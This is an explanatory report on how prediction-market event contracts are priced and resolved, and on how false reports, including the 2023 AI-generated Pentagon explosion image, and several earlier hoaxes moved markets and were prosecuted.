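# Synthetic media and the manipulation of event-contract markets

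## What is an event contract, and who decides how it pays out?

An event contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event occurs, and nothing if it does not. The event may be a team's victory, a rise in inflation, a ceasefire or the fall of a town. People trade these contracts on prediction markets, the best known of which are Kalshi and Polymarket. After the event or its deadline, someone has to decide whether the event happened. That decision is the contract's resolution, and the payment that follows is its settlement.

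Traders and the people who resolve contracts both rely on information such as news reports, official figures, maps and photographs. Some of it may be synthetic media, meaning images, audio, video or documents that AI has generated or substantially altered. A fake picture of an explosion could move a contract's price for an hour, and a fake document could, at least in principle, mislead whoever decides which side gets paid.

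US exchanges have listed event contracts since the 1990s, at first on subjects such as insured property losses, bankruptcy counts, crop yields and the weather, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The exchanges added about five new contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021 and roughly 1,600 in 2025.

### One trade, from purchase to payout

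Suppose a contract on whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by 30 June trades at 60 cents. One trader buys 100 "Yes" contracts for $60, and another buys 100 "No" contracts at 40 cents each, for $40. The winner collects the combined $100, so the Yes holder makes $40 if the ceasefire is signed by the deadline, and the No holder makes $60 if it isn't.

Neither of them has to wait until June. If hopeful news lifts the price to 75 cents in May, the Yes holder can sell for $75 and make a $15 profit, whatever the two countries do afterwards. Because traders can sell early, someone who spreads false news can profit by pushing the price up for an afternoon, even if they are wrong about the ceasefire.

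The price is usually read as a probability because of the same arithmetic. A contract bought at price *c*, on an event with probability *p*, earns *p* − *c* on average. Anyone who puts the chance of a ceasefire at 70% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract bought at 60 cents, and has a reason to keep buying until the price has risen. Anyone who puts it at 50% has a reason to sell. A price of 60 cents therefore looks like the market's estimate of a 60% chance. The Congressional Research Service says this reading holds "in liquid markets".

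The price can differ from the probability even when nobody is cheating. With a fee of one cent per contract, a buyer at 60 cents breaks even only if the true chance is 61%, so small errors in the price are not worth correcting. The smallest allowed price step also limits accuracy. In a 2022 filing, Kalshi set that step for one contract at one cent, which leaves no accurate price for a one-in-a-thousand event. Waiting for the payout lowers the price too. If savings earn 4%, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in a year is worth about 96 cents today. Finally, some buyers want insurance. A shipping company that would lose heavily if a strait closed might sensibly pay 30 cents for a contract it thinks has a 25% chance of paying.

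A less obvious problem is that the price depends on how much money traders stake on each side, so it need not equal their average belief. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cites the economist Charles Manski's 2006 work on how prices map to beliefs. In a simple version of the argument, every trader stakes the same budget, on Yes if they think the chance is above the price *p* and on No if they think it is below. If a share *F* of the money goes on Yes, it buys *F*/*p* Yes contracts for each unit of money in the market, and the rest buys (1 − *F*)/(1 − *p*) No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No, so the two quantities must be equal, which happens only when *F* = *p*. A price of 60 cents then means that 60% of the money came from people who put the chance above 60%. The average belief of all traders could be as low as 36%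 or as high as 84%.

Thin trading is the most damaging failure and the one that matters most for manipulation. Market depth is how much a trader can buy or sell before the price moves much. When depth is low, one determined buyer can set the price. Ibrahim and Zaki examined 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 and found 44,976 episodes in which a price moved by at least five percentage points during concentrated, one-sided trading. They rightly do not claim that any of these episodes was manipulation. An honest trader who places a big order can cause the same kind of jump, since others may suspect that the trader has better information.

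They also estimated that moving a market by five points and having the press then quote its odds would take about $0.7–1.0 million in trading. The figure was similar for obscure and prominent markets because journalists seldom quote the markets that are cheap to move. It is only a rough guide, since it is a ratio of two observed quantities (the money that accompanied such moves and the rate of citation). It also concerns influence over the news, and someone who only wants to profit from the contract doesn't need press coverage.

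### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi is a designated contract market, which means it is an exchange registered with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC regulates derivatives, and Kalshi must follow its rules. In July 2026, for example, the CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended an emergency rule that Kalshi had adopted to force the liquidation of certain existing trades. The order also directed the exchange to fulfil open trades involving Michigan residents. To carry out such an order, an exchange must know who its customers are and where they live.

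Polymarket runs two venues. In 2022 the company settled federal charges that it had run an unregistered derivatives market, and it moved offshore. Its international venue runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and uses cryptocurrency. At the end of 2025 it opened a separate US exchange, which takes dollars, is regulated by the CFTC and offers a much narrower range of contracts. The Associated Press' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026) quotes Todd Phillips of the Roosevelt Institute, who has written extensively on prediction markets: "Polymarket International is where anything goes." Americans were banned from the offshore venue but regularly got around the ban.

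Every trade on the international venue is public, but the ledger identifies the trader only by a wallet address, and trading pages show that address or a nickname. Anyone can see that one account bought heavily before a price jump, but it is harder to find out who owns the account. Owners can still be identified. *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a soldier faces charges over bets that the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro would be captured. The bets allegedly turned a $33,000 stake into more than $400,000.

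The firmest recent figures for trading in event contracts cover elections. In the Pew Research Center analysis *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, Radde (2026) put trading on the 2026 US midterms at $2.7 billion across the two platforms, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections. Traders had already exchanged $3.1 billion in contracts on the 2028 elections. In July 2026, the Associated Press reported $26.6 billion in trading across all subjects, up from $9.75 billion the previous October. The $26.6 billion makes sense only as a monthly total, and about two-thirds of it was on Kalshi.

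The numbers since then are much larger and less well sourced. ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026) reports that volume for a single week in September, with Kalshi at 80.5%. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026), an AI-generated news item, credits its figure to the investment firm a16z crypto. The two figures are at least consistent, but the October total is notional, which normally means that each contract counts at its full $1 face value, even if it traded for a few cents.

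These totals are a poor guide to trading in a contract on a missile strike or a besieged town. Sports reportedly account for more than 85% of Kalshi's volume. CFTC rules restrict contracts on war at registered exchanges, so contracts on front lines tend to trade on the offshore venue, and many of them are small.

### From the rule text to a result

One of these contracts concerned Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading records, lists $289,000 in volume from 576 traders for it. For comparison, a contract on a permanent peace deal between the US and Iran by the end of June 2026 drew about $27 million. The Myrnohrad rules have nearly every feature at issue in later disputes.

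Polymarket tells its users that a contract's title describes the question but the rules define how it resolves. In this case the question was whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025. Under the rules, the town would count as captured if any part of the intersection of Vatutina Street and Puhachova Street appeared in red on a particular map of the war by 11:59 pm Eastern Time that day. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington, publishes the map.

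That map was the contract's resolution source, meaning the map, agency, instrument or news reporting that decides the outcome under a contract's rules. A map is an attractive choice because anyone can look at it and see whether a crossing is red. But the contract therefore paid out based on the colour of the map, and only indirectly on the position of Russian troops.

A contract's wording determines how small a change to the map is enough to satisfy it. A related contract, also listed by Struct, used the same map and a deadline of 30 November but required red shading over the entire municipality, allowing for a sliver of grey along the border. A mapmaker's error at one junction could have satisfied the test for the crossing but not the test for the whole municipality.

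Both contracts had the same fallbacks. If the ISW map became unavailable, DeepStateMap, another online map of the front, could replace it. If both became permanently unavailable, the contracts could be resolved by "a consensus of credible reporting". The rules did not list credible outlets, specify how many had to agree, or give a method for weighing conflicting reports. Kalshi's *ENTITYOUTCOME*, a set of terms for sports contracts, is more definite. It ranks its sources, starting with the sport's governing body, then the official website or data feed, then named broadcasters and news agencies such as the Associated Press and Reuters. But Kalshi ignores revisions published after the contract expires, so a wrong result would stand if the source corrected it too late.

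The Myrnohrad fallbacks applied when a map was missing. The only provision for a map that was online but wrong was that temporary glitches or errors "will not be considered". The rules did not define a temporary error or name anyone to identify one. Under another clause, once Russia had captured the crossing, any later loss of control would not count. If the crossing turned red for an hour and then turned back, someone would therefore have to look beyond the map to tell whether this was an error, which the rules disregarded, or a capture and a retreat, which counted as a Yes. The problem arose on the contract's last day, when the map showed a false Russian advance after an unauthorised edit, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*.

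Under a final clause, the contract would resolve to Yes if Russia gained actual control of the area through a negotiated settlement, whatever the map's colour. An announcement of such a deal would not be enough on its own. The rules named no source for judging actual control.

### When the exchange decides

On Kalshi, the exchange's own staff determine the result after a contract expires, using the contract's terms and the named source, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*. This takes from one hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the data arrive. In one set of contract terms, Kalshi reserves the right to open an outcome review before settlement "at its sole discretion", and to determine the payouts itself if the source yields no value. An Outcome Review Committee of the company's board ranks above the staff, and its determinations are binding. A trader who disagrees has no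 independent appeal, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*.

Kalshi used this discretion in early 2026 on a contract concerning Iran. The contract had drawn about $21.7 million in trading when Kalshi halted it on 28 February, after the person at its centre died. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that Kalshi settled positions at the last price traded before the death, so neither side received the full dollar. In March, Kalshi filed a rule amendment that makes this power explicit and also lets the exchange halt trading when it "reasonably believes" that such a death has occurred or is imminent.

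A false rumour can normally distort a contract's price without changing its final payout. But when a contract settles at its last traded price, a rumour that moves the market shortly before that price is taken could change what everyone receives. There is no sign that this happened in the Iran case.

### The optimistic oracle

Polymarket's international venue resolves contracts in more than one way. For contracts on whether an asset such as bitcoin will rise or fall within a set period, a data service called Chainlink supplies an average price at the start and another at the end, and software compares them. This process doesn't use photographs or press releases. Polymarket Guide's *Oracles* also describes the company's Markets Team, which writes rules and resolves some markets itself.

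Questions about wars, deals and announcements usually go to an optimistic oracle, a procedure in which a proposed outcome stands unless someone posts a bond to challenge it. The operator is UMA, a blockchain project with its own tradable token. Polymarket sets out the steps:

1. A proposer submits an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. A correct, unchallenged proposal earns the bond back plus a reward. A wrong or premature one forfeits the bond.
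2. Other people have two hours to dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the outcome stands.
3. A dispute opens a second round, with a new proposal and a new chance to challenge it.
4. A second dispute sends the question to UMA's token holders. For 24 to 48 hours anyone interested can submit evidence and argue in UMA's channels on Discord, a chat service. The vote then takes about 48 hours.

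An undisputed contract resolves about two hours after the proposal, and a disputed one in four to six days. Polymarket may also publish "additional context" to clarify an open contract's rules, but the clarification cannot change the question's basic intent.

The design is cheap to run because most outcomes are obvious and undisputed. It depends on someone checking within two hours and having the evidence and $750 to risk. The standard bond is also small compared with the sums that can depend on a result. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports that traders have fought over several token votes and that a lawsuit filed in 2026 alleges that Polymarket's resolution process is itself open to manipulation.

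Polymarket's documentation still says anyone can propose an outcome, but many markets now accept proposals only from whitelisted addresses. The change followed a UMA vote in August 2025, which The Block covered in *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires an address to have at least five proposals in the past six months and an accuracy above 95%. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) counted 177 addresses on the list that November, and reported that incorrect proposals had fallen by 59% and disputes by 68% in a first-month comparison. These are UMA's own before-and-after figures, and the mix of questions may also have changed. A track-record requirement would still be expected to reduce careless proposals, but it would do less to stop an experienced proposer who has been fooled by a fake.

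The system also gives its operators more control than the word "decentralised" suggests. In July 2026, OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits blockchain code, reviewed the software linking UMA to Polymarket's newer contracts. In that version, a trusted resolver has to settle each request before the result counts, administrators can change the bond and the challenge period for individual questions, and a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can enter a result by a separate route. Nothing in the code prevents a market from staying unresolved indefinitely. The operators' powers could stop a false result, but they also mean that a few people's judgement of the evidence can be decisive.

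### The price and the evidence

One use of a convincing fake is information-based manipulation, which means spreading false information to move a price. For example, a manipulator buys Yes at 30 cents, spreads a false report that lifts the price to 45, and sells. The manipulator keeps the profit even if the contract later resolves correctly to No. This works only if enough traders believe the report, or expect others to believe it, until the manipulator has sold.

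Resolution manipulation means changing the source, evidence or vote that decides a contract, without changing the event itself. The manipulator does not need most traders to believe the fake, and widespread belief may even reduce the profit by raising the contract's price. If most traders are sure that a town has not fallen, Yes contracts cost a few cents, but each pays a dollar if the map, the exchange's staff or the token holders record that it has. The fake has to deceive the few people who decide the outcome, at the time they decide, and survive any later review.

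Insider trading is a different offence because the information is true. The soldier in the Maduro case is accused of profiting from an operation that really took place. Causing the event is different again. If an athlete loses on purpose, or an official delays an announcement to suit a bet, the contract resolves accurately, but on an outcome that someone brought about for the bet. Kalshi bars people from trading a contract if they have material non-public information about it or can influence its outcome. It also bars employees of the source agency, who might learn a figure early or be able to alter it.

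The categories can overlap. If a fake report sends bitcoin down for an hour, a contract on bitcoin's price in that hour will correctly resolve to "Down", because the report caused a real fall. A contract on a missile strike is different, because false reports of a strike cannot make one happen.

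## What did the fake Pentagon explosion image do to markets in May 2023?

On the morning of Monday 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside a large building spread on Twitter (now X) with false claims that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. The S&P 500 stock index dipped for a few minutes and recovered. *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), a Bloomberg story published in the Los Angeles Times, called this "possibly the first instance of an AI-generated image moving the market".

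The case concerns shares, not event contracts, but journalists timed both the posts and the prices to the minute, which is rare for a false report. Their timings show that the market's fall was over before a fake Bloomberg account posted the fake photo, although in a common version of the story that post caused the fall.

### From Facebook to the trading feeds

According to the Los Angeles Times, the image first appeared on Facebook, on an account that also posted material related to QAnon, a US conspiracy movement. *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion go viral* (Saliba, 2023) describes a tweet of the image at about 8:42 a.m. Eastern Time, though ABC News could not confirm that it was the first. Joseph Menn of the Washington Post later reported that the earliest confirmed tweet came from @CBKNEWS121, a pro-Russian account that promoted conspiracy theories.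 The television station WUSA9 named the conflict-monitoring account OSINTdefender as the first poster, but put its tweet just after 9 a.m.

Many of the accounts that spread the claim had blue ticks. Twitter had once given the tick only to accounts it judged authentic and notable, but by then anyone could buy one for $8 a month (Gizmodo, 2023).

The picture was on Twitter for more than an hour, including the first half-hour of stock trading, before the reported fall. Much larger accounts then spread it. RT, a Russian state-backed broadcaster with over three million followers, posted the claim at 10:03 and later deleted the post. The 10:03 time comes only from NBC News Clone's *Fake picture of explosion at Pentagon spooks Twitter*, a rewritten copy of an NBC report, so it is less certain than the others.

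At 10:06 the claim reached accounts that traders follow. The fullest timing of these posts is in a Washington Post report, reprinted as The Day's *A tweet about a Pentagon explosion was fake. It still went viral*. An account called Walter Bloomberg, which had more than 650,000 followers and no known link to the Bloomberg company, posted a one-line "initial report" of a large explosion. It included no picture. Price readings come from CNN's *‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023). Together they give this sequence:

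| Eastern Time | Posts and statements | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10:06 | Walter Bloomberg and a second market-news account post the claim as text | S&P 500 up 0.02% on the day; the Dow Jones index begins to fall |
| 10:08 | A third market-news account repeats it | |
| 10:09 | | S&P 500 down 0.15% on the day |
| 10:10 | A fire department spokesman gets a first call about the rumour | Dow about 80 points lower than at 10:06 |
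| 10:11 | "Bloomberg Feed", an impostor account, posts the claim with the image | S&P 500 positive again |
| 10:13 | | Dow fully recovered |
| 10:17 | Walter Bloomberg says that an account behind the report has deleted its tweet | |
| 10:24 | Walter Bloomberg relays a Pentagon spokesperson's denial | |
| 10:27 | The Arlington fire department denies the explosion | |

Bloomberg Feed had a blue tick and looked like a real news service, but it had fewer than 1,000 followers. The market fall began five minutes before the account posted, so the post could not have started it. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Pentagon Explosion Image Triggers Stock Market Crash* (2023), an AI-written entry in an incident database, still places the account first in the sequence of events.

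### A fall of about 13 points

CNN's readings imply a fall of 0.17 percentage points in three minutes. *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* (The Independent, 2023) cited Insider's figure of a 0.26% fall by 10:10. *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* (The New Arab, 2023), an AFP report, put the low at 0.29% below Friday's close, and Bloomberg rounded the fall to 0.3%.

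These figures can all be right. CNN gave a reading for 10:09, and the Dow kept falling until about 10:10, so the S&P 500 probably reached its low in the next minute. The brokerage CAPIS lists Friday's close as 4,191.98, which makes 0.3% about 12.6 points. The companies in the index were then worth roughly $35 trillion, so a 0.3% fall cut their market value by about $105 billion, and a 0.15% fall cut it by about half that.

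PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) reproduces a viral post in which The Kobeissi Letter, a markets newsletter, claimed that the index fell 30 points and that this caused a "$500 billion market cap swing". Thirty points would have been 0.7%, more than twice the fall Bloomberg reported.

The 30-point figure may have come from a different instrument. XTB's *Big fake news about a large explosion at Pentagon moved markets* (2023) reports that the broker's US500, a product that follows the index, dropped 30 points to 4,180. That low is almost exactly 0.29% below the index's Friday close, but the drop would have started at 4,210, and the index itself was near 4,193 at 10:06, according to CNN. A 30-point fall was worth about $250 billion, so the $500 billion claim is correct only if it adds the fall and the recovery together.

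Even the smaller figure of $105 billion doesn't measure investors' losses, because it applies a momentary price to every share in existence, and only a small fraction of them changed hands in those minutes. People who sold near the low lost out to those who bought from them, and anyone who did nothing was back where they started by 10:13. The move was unusually fast but ordinary in size. CAPIS put the average overnight trading range at about 21 points over ten days.

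Treasury bonds and gold briefly rose, as they often do when investors are frightened, according to an Associated Press fact check carried by the Dumas Clarion. XTB recorded a fall in the dollar index from 103.290 to 103.169, or about 0.1%. International Business Times' *Bitcoin Experiences Flash Crash After Fake Image Of Explosion Near Pentagon Goes Viral* reported that bitcoin slipped to $26,500 and rebounded 1.4% to $26,882 several minutes later, a small move to call a flash crash.

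### Prices recovered before the denial

Several outlets credited officials with the recovery. The Donut (2023), a newsletter, described a half-hour slide that ended minutes after the fire department's statement. International Business Times also reported that the recovery came after officials confirmed that the image was a hoax. The Standard's version of Bloomberg's story, *Bogus photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks*, says that the index rebounded after the Pentagon's denial.

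The minute-by-minute readings are better evidence, and they indicate instead that the S&P 500 recovered before the official statements circulated. The index was positive 13 minutes before Walter Bloomberg relayed the Pentagon's denial and 16 minutes before the fire department posted. AFP's less precise description of a ten-minute dip also puts the recovery before either statement.

Prominent fact-checkers were also too late to limit the fall. According to Black Dot Research's *[Trendwatch] Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI) and Disinformation*, Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, posted his analysis of the image eight minutes before the fire department's statement, so at about 10:19. Both indexes had recovered by then, although Black Dot Research suggests that fast work by independent fact-checkers probably prevented a deeper fall.

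Traders corrected the price by buying, though it is less clear why they bought. Some may have noticed that nobody else was posting pictures of a large explosion in a busy area, while others may buy after any sudden drop. The correction needed people with enough money and confidence to trade against the rumour. Unlike the S&P 500, a small event contract may have no such traders watching when a rumour spreads.

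Captain Nate Hiner, the fire department's spokesman, told the Washington Post that he realised in about five minutes that the reports were false. His emergency software had sent no alert, the list of active 911 calls showed nothing near the Pentagon, and he found no eyewitnesses on Twitter. He did not post a denial until 10:27 a.m., after contacting spokesmen at the Defense Department and the Pentagon's police. The denial had 78,000 views by 4 p.m., while Walter Bloomberg's false post had passed 730,000 by 1:50 p.m.

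### Was it the picture, the words or the machines?

The false report probably caused the dip. Prices began to fall in the same minute that large market-news accounts posted it, and the rise in gold and Treasury bonds fits a brief scare. Investors were already nervous because the US government was close to a default over its debt ceiling. Hetzner (2023), in *Pentagon attack hoax that triggered brief market selloff*, notes that yields on Treasury bills maturing in June had hit a record 5.9%. That anxiety may have made the fall larger, but it does not explain why prices fell and fully recovered within seven minutes. Still, this was one small move on one morning, and Snopes (2023) sensibly says only that the photo "may have" caused it.

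The picture's contribution is harder to determine. It may have started the rumour and made it more believable, and ZeroHedge, a financial blog with 1.6 million Twitter followers, posted it soon after 10:06. But Walter Bloomberg's post was only text, and so was the false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account that made share prices fall in 2013. Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Washington Post, "This isn't an AI issue, per se." She thought anyone with Photoshop experience could have made the image, and probably a better one. She thought the bigger problem was that Twitter had lost the signals that had helped people judge whether breaking news there was trustworthy.

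Market commentators blamed trading algorithms. Adam Kobeissi, who edits The Kobeissi Letter, told the Associated Press that automated systems turn headlines into trades within milliseconds. This is plausible, and because such systems read headlines, it would again mean that the words mattered more than the picture. *AI versus AI in Financial Crimes and Detection* (2024) states as fact that AI systems detected the posts and bet on a fall, and that bots had boosted the original post. Neither claim is well supported. Nobody appears to have published trading records showing who sold. The analysis firm Cyabra found about 3,785 accounts mentioning the hoax and told ABC News that the verified ones did not appear to be coordinated.

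Pat O'Hare of Briefing.com, a market analysis service, also thought that trading machines had reacted, but told AFP that the decline was small for such bad news. A rough calculation supports his view. The Dow lost over 7% when trading resumed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If traders expected a real attack on the Pentagon to cause a 7% loss, a 0.3% fall implies that they gave the report about a 4% chance of being true. If they imagined a smaller incident, the implied chance would be higher. Most of the market either did not believe the report or did not react to it in time.

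### An unknown maker and a flawed picture

Reporters never established who made the image or why. Menn's report traced an early tweet but did not identify the image's maker, and the Washington Post could not determine who ran Bloomberg Feed. Black Dot Research considered Russian state disinformation plausible but said the link was uncertain.

No one showed that anyone had traded on the hoax. Hetzner pointed out that a bad actor would have had time to profit, "if that had in fact been the plan all along". The episode is evidence that a false report can move a price, but the motive is unknown, so it is not a proven case of information-based manipulation.

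The image was very likely AI-generated, but this is unconfirmed. 9News reported that Siwei Lyu's forensic laboratory at the University at Buffalo ran the picture through a detection algorithm and concluded that it may have come from a generative model. Waters said he was "confident" that it was AI-generated. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told CNN that the building and fence contained structural mistakes that would not appear if someone had added smoke to a real photograph. These are all inferences from the picture, because nobody produced the original file, the prompt or an admission from its maker.

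The mistakes in the image were easy to see on inspection. The fence merged into the crowd barriers, grass faded into concrete, and a streetlamp stood both in front of a barrier and behind it. Image generators of that period could reproduce the look of a fence or a lamp without placing them consistently in space, so objects blended where they overlapped. Hiner said that no building in Arlington looked like the one in the image.

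A newer fake may have none of these faults. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a study of recent image generators, warns that recognisable local details and legible signs can make a false emergency picture more credible. As generators improve, the absence of visible faults becomes weaker evidence that a picture is real. In a simple example, a picture is equally likely to be real or fake, and real photographs never contain such faults. If 90% of fakes have visible faults, a picture without any is about 91% likely to be real. If only 10% of fakes have them, the figure drops to about 53%.

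Neither Hiner's checks nor one of Waters's arguments depended on the quality of the image. Waters told a local television station that if a bomb went off in Washington, there would be "scores and scores of pictures" and people saying they had seen it. The absence of other pictures was strong evidence that the image was fake because the supposed explosion was in the middle of a capital city, but it would be much weaker evidence in a besieged town with few working phones, the kind of place some event contracts are about.

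## What do other false-news cases show about price moves, profits and punishment?

Several other false reports are better documented than the Pentagon image because investigators found the person responsible and, in two cases, examined the trades. Most of these hoaxers used only text, a few lines written under a name that traders or journalists trusted.

| Case | False report and channel | Price move | Duration | Hoaxer's trades | Legal outcome |
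|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, August 2000 | Fake company press release, sent through a distribution service | Down 59% | 16-minute fall, full recovery the same day | $241,000 profit | 44 months in prison, about $456,000 to pay |
| Whitehaven Coal, January 2013 | Fake bank press release, sent to news outlets | Down 8.8% | Full recovery within 72 minutes | None known | 20-month sentence, released on a bond |
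| Audience, January 2013 | Twitter account imitating a research firm | Down 28% | Near-full recovery 19 minutes after the sharp fall began | $9 profit | $217 to pay (with Sarepta) |
| Sarepta, January 2013 | Twitter account imitating another research firm | Down 16% | Most of the fall reversed within 5 minutes | $88 profit | See Audience |
| White House tweet, April 2013 | Hacked Associated Press account | Dow Jones index down about 1% | A few minutes | None known | US charges against two hackers |
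| Vinci, November 2016 | Fake company press release, emailed to news agencies | Down 18% | Still down over 4% at the close | Unknown | Bloomberg fined €3 million |
| SEC account, January 2024 | Hijacked government account on X | Bitcoin up almost 3%, then below its starting price | False post online for 25 minutes | Unknown | 14 months in prison for one conspirator |
| Tariff pause, April 2025 | Misreported interview, on X and then on news services | S&P 500 from a steep loss to a 3.4% gain | Minutes | None known | None known |

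### Betting on the correction

Mark Jakob, aged 23, had recently left a job at Internet Wire, which distributed press releases. In August 2000 he sold short 3,000 shares in Emulex, a Californian technology company, at about $80 each. A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. The price rose above $113 instead, so he faced a loss of more than $97,000.

According to a complaint by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2000), which regulates the share markets, Jakob then used an alias to email Internet Wire as if he were acting for Emulex, and told it to issue a press release. The release falsely announced that the chief executive had resigned, that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts and that a reported profit would become a loss. Internet Wire published it at 9:30 a.m. on 25 August. At 10:13 a news service ran a headline based on it, and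 the share price collapsed over the next 16 minutes. It fell from $103.94 to $43, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001), but recovered to close that day at $105.75.

Jakob profited from both the fall in the share price and its recovery. Just before Nasdaq halted trading, he bought back the shares he had sold short and made over $54,000, or about $18 a share. Minutes later he bought another 3,500 shares, which he sold after three days for a profit of more than $186,000, or about $53 a share. More than three-quarters of his gain came from the recovery. Because he knew the report was false, he knew the price would probably go back up.

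James Craig, a trader in Scotland, tried to profit only from the recovery in share prices after his false news, and did badly. The SEC (2015) alleged that in January 2013 he set up a Twitter account with the logo of Muddy Waters, a securities research firm, and a name similar to its founder's. On 29 January he used it to claim that the US Justice Department was investigating Audience, a maker of noise-suppression technology. Audience's shares fell from $12.35 to $8.87. The next day he imitated another firm, Citron Research, and claimed that the US drug regulator had seized trial papers from Sarepta, a drug company. Sarepta's shares fell from $29.30 to $24.50.

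Each time, Craig bought shares about ten minutes after the price began to drop, when it had already passed its low. He made about $9 on $3,549 of Audience shares and about $88 on $19,537 of Sarepta shares. If he had bought at the exact low both times and sold once prices had recovered, the same money would have earned him about $4,400. Craig could move a share price with a free Twitter account, but a large profit required better timing and much more capital.

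Investors lost far more than either man gained. The SEC estimated that people who sold Audience and Sarepta shares during the falls lost about $1.5 million. The SEC's *United States of America v. Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001) reports that investors lost $110 million in the Emulex case, more than 450 times Jakob's profit.

### Hoaxers with other aims

On 7 January 2013 Jonathan Moylan, an Australian activist who wanted to stop a coal mine, issued a fake press release in the name of ANZ, a large bank. It said ANZ had withdrawn a A$1.2 billion loan for the mine, which Whitehaven Coal planned to build. AAP, the national news agency, reported this at 12:18 p.m., and Whitehaven's shares dropped from A$3.52 to A$3.21. AAP retracted the story at 12:39, and Whitehaven halted trading two minutes later. The shares reopened at A$3.53.

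Many reports put the damage at A$314 million, the brief fall in the value of all Whitehaven's shares. InvestSMART's *Don't believe the hype over the cost of Whitehaven hoax* estimated sellers' losses more carefully, using a record reporters had obtained of every trade in the 23 minutes before the halt. About 2.9 million shares changed hands in that time. Comparing each price with A$3.52 showed that sellers could have lost at most A$450,360 in total, about one seven-hundredth of the headline figure.

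The same distinction matters for Emulex, whose market value fell by $2.2 billion. Sellers of the 2.3 million shares that traded during the fall could have lost at most about $140 million, so the SEC's figure of $110 million is plausible. Losses that large would mean, though, that much of the selling took place near the bottom.

On 23 April 2013, three months after Moylan's hoax, hackers used the Associated Press' Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. The Dow fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported Syria's government, claimed responsibility. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged two of its alleged members over a campaign that included the tweet. The group's aims were political, and no trading profit has come to light.

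Shortly after his hoaxes, Craig implied in a Twitter exchange that whoever was responsible would be hard to find and could be liable for securities fraud only if they had made a profit. Moylan's case shows that a hoaxer without a trading profit can still face prison, at least in Australia. A court there sentenced him to 20 months for spreading false information to the market, then released him on a two-year good-behaviour bond, Zee News reported.

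Sentences have not followed profits closely. Jakob, who pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud, received 44 months in prison. He also had to give up about $353,000 in gains, avoided losses and interest, and pay a $102,642 penalty. Craig faced both criminal charges and the civil case, according to the SEC (2015). The civil case ended in 2019, more than six years after the tweets, with an order to pay $217 (SEC, *Court Enters Final Judgment Against James Alan Craig*, 2019). He neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

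### False on the day, true soon afterwards

Prosecutors said the hijacking of the SEC's X account had a financial aim. On 9 January 2024, a post on the account announced that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin, which let people invest in bitcoin through an ordinary share-trading account. Investors had been waiting for the decision. The SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, soon wrote on his personal account that the post was unauthorised. The unauthorised post stayed up for 25 minutes, according to Fortune's *The SEC's X account got hacked by a 25-year-old* (2024).

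Fortune's *Alabama man pleads guilty to role in SEC social media account hack* (2025) reported that Bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just under $48,000, then dropped to around $45,200 after the denial. The rise was less than 3%, and the fall left the price about 3% below where it started. The small rise makes sense if traders already thought approval likely. The size of the fall is harder to explain. The denial may have made some traders doubt that approval was coming, or people who had bought with borrowed money may have had to sell. The SEC approved the funds the next day.

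Eric Council, an Alabama man in his twenties, had used a fake ID to take over the phone number of someone with access to the account. He passed the access codes to others, who published the post. The Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced in Hack of SEC X Account that Spiked* describes the scheme as an attempt "to manipulate the value of Bitcoin". But according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months in Connection with Securities and Exchange*, Council pleaded guilty to a conspiracy involving identity theft and access device fraud, so his conviction did not require proof that anyone had traded. The court also ordered him to forfeit $50,000, The Defiant's *Eric Council Jr. Sentenced to 14 Months* reported.

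The tariff rumour of 7 April 2025 was also premature, and it appears to have begun as a mistake. Share prices were falling after President Donald Trump announced steep tariffs on imports. In a television interview, White House adviser Kevin Hassett gave a noncommittal answer to a question about a 90-day pause. Posts on X turned his answer into a report that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. The Walter Bloomberg account, which had also spread the Pentagon rumour, repeated the report, as did CNBC and Reuters. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7% that morning, was up 3.4% within minutes of the report, then fell back after the White House called the report fake. Two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries, though not China, and the index rose 9.5%.

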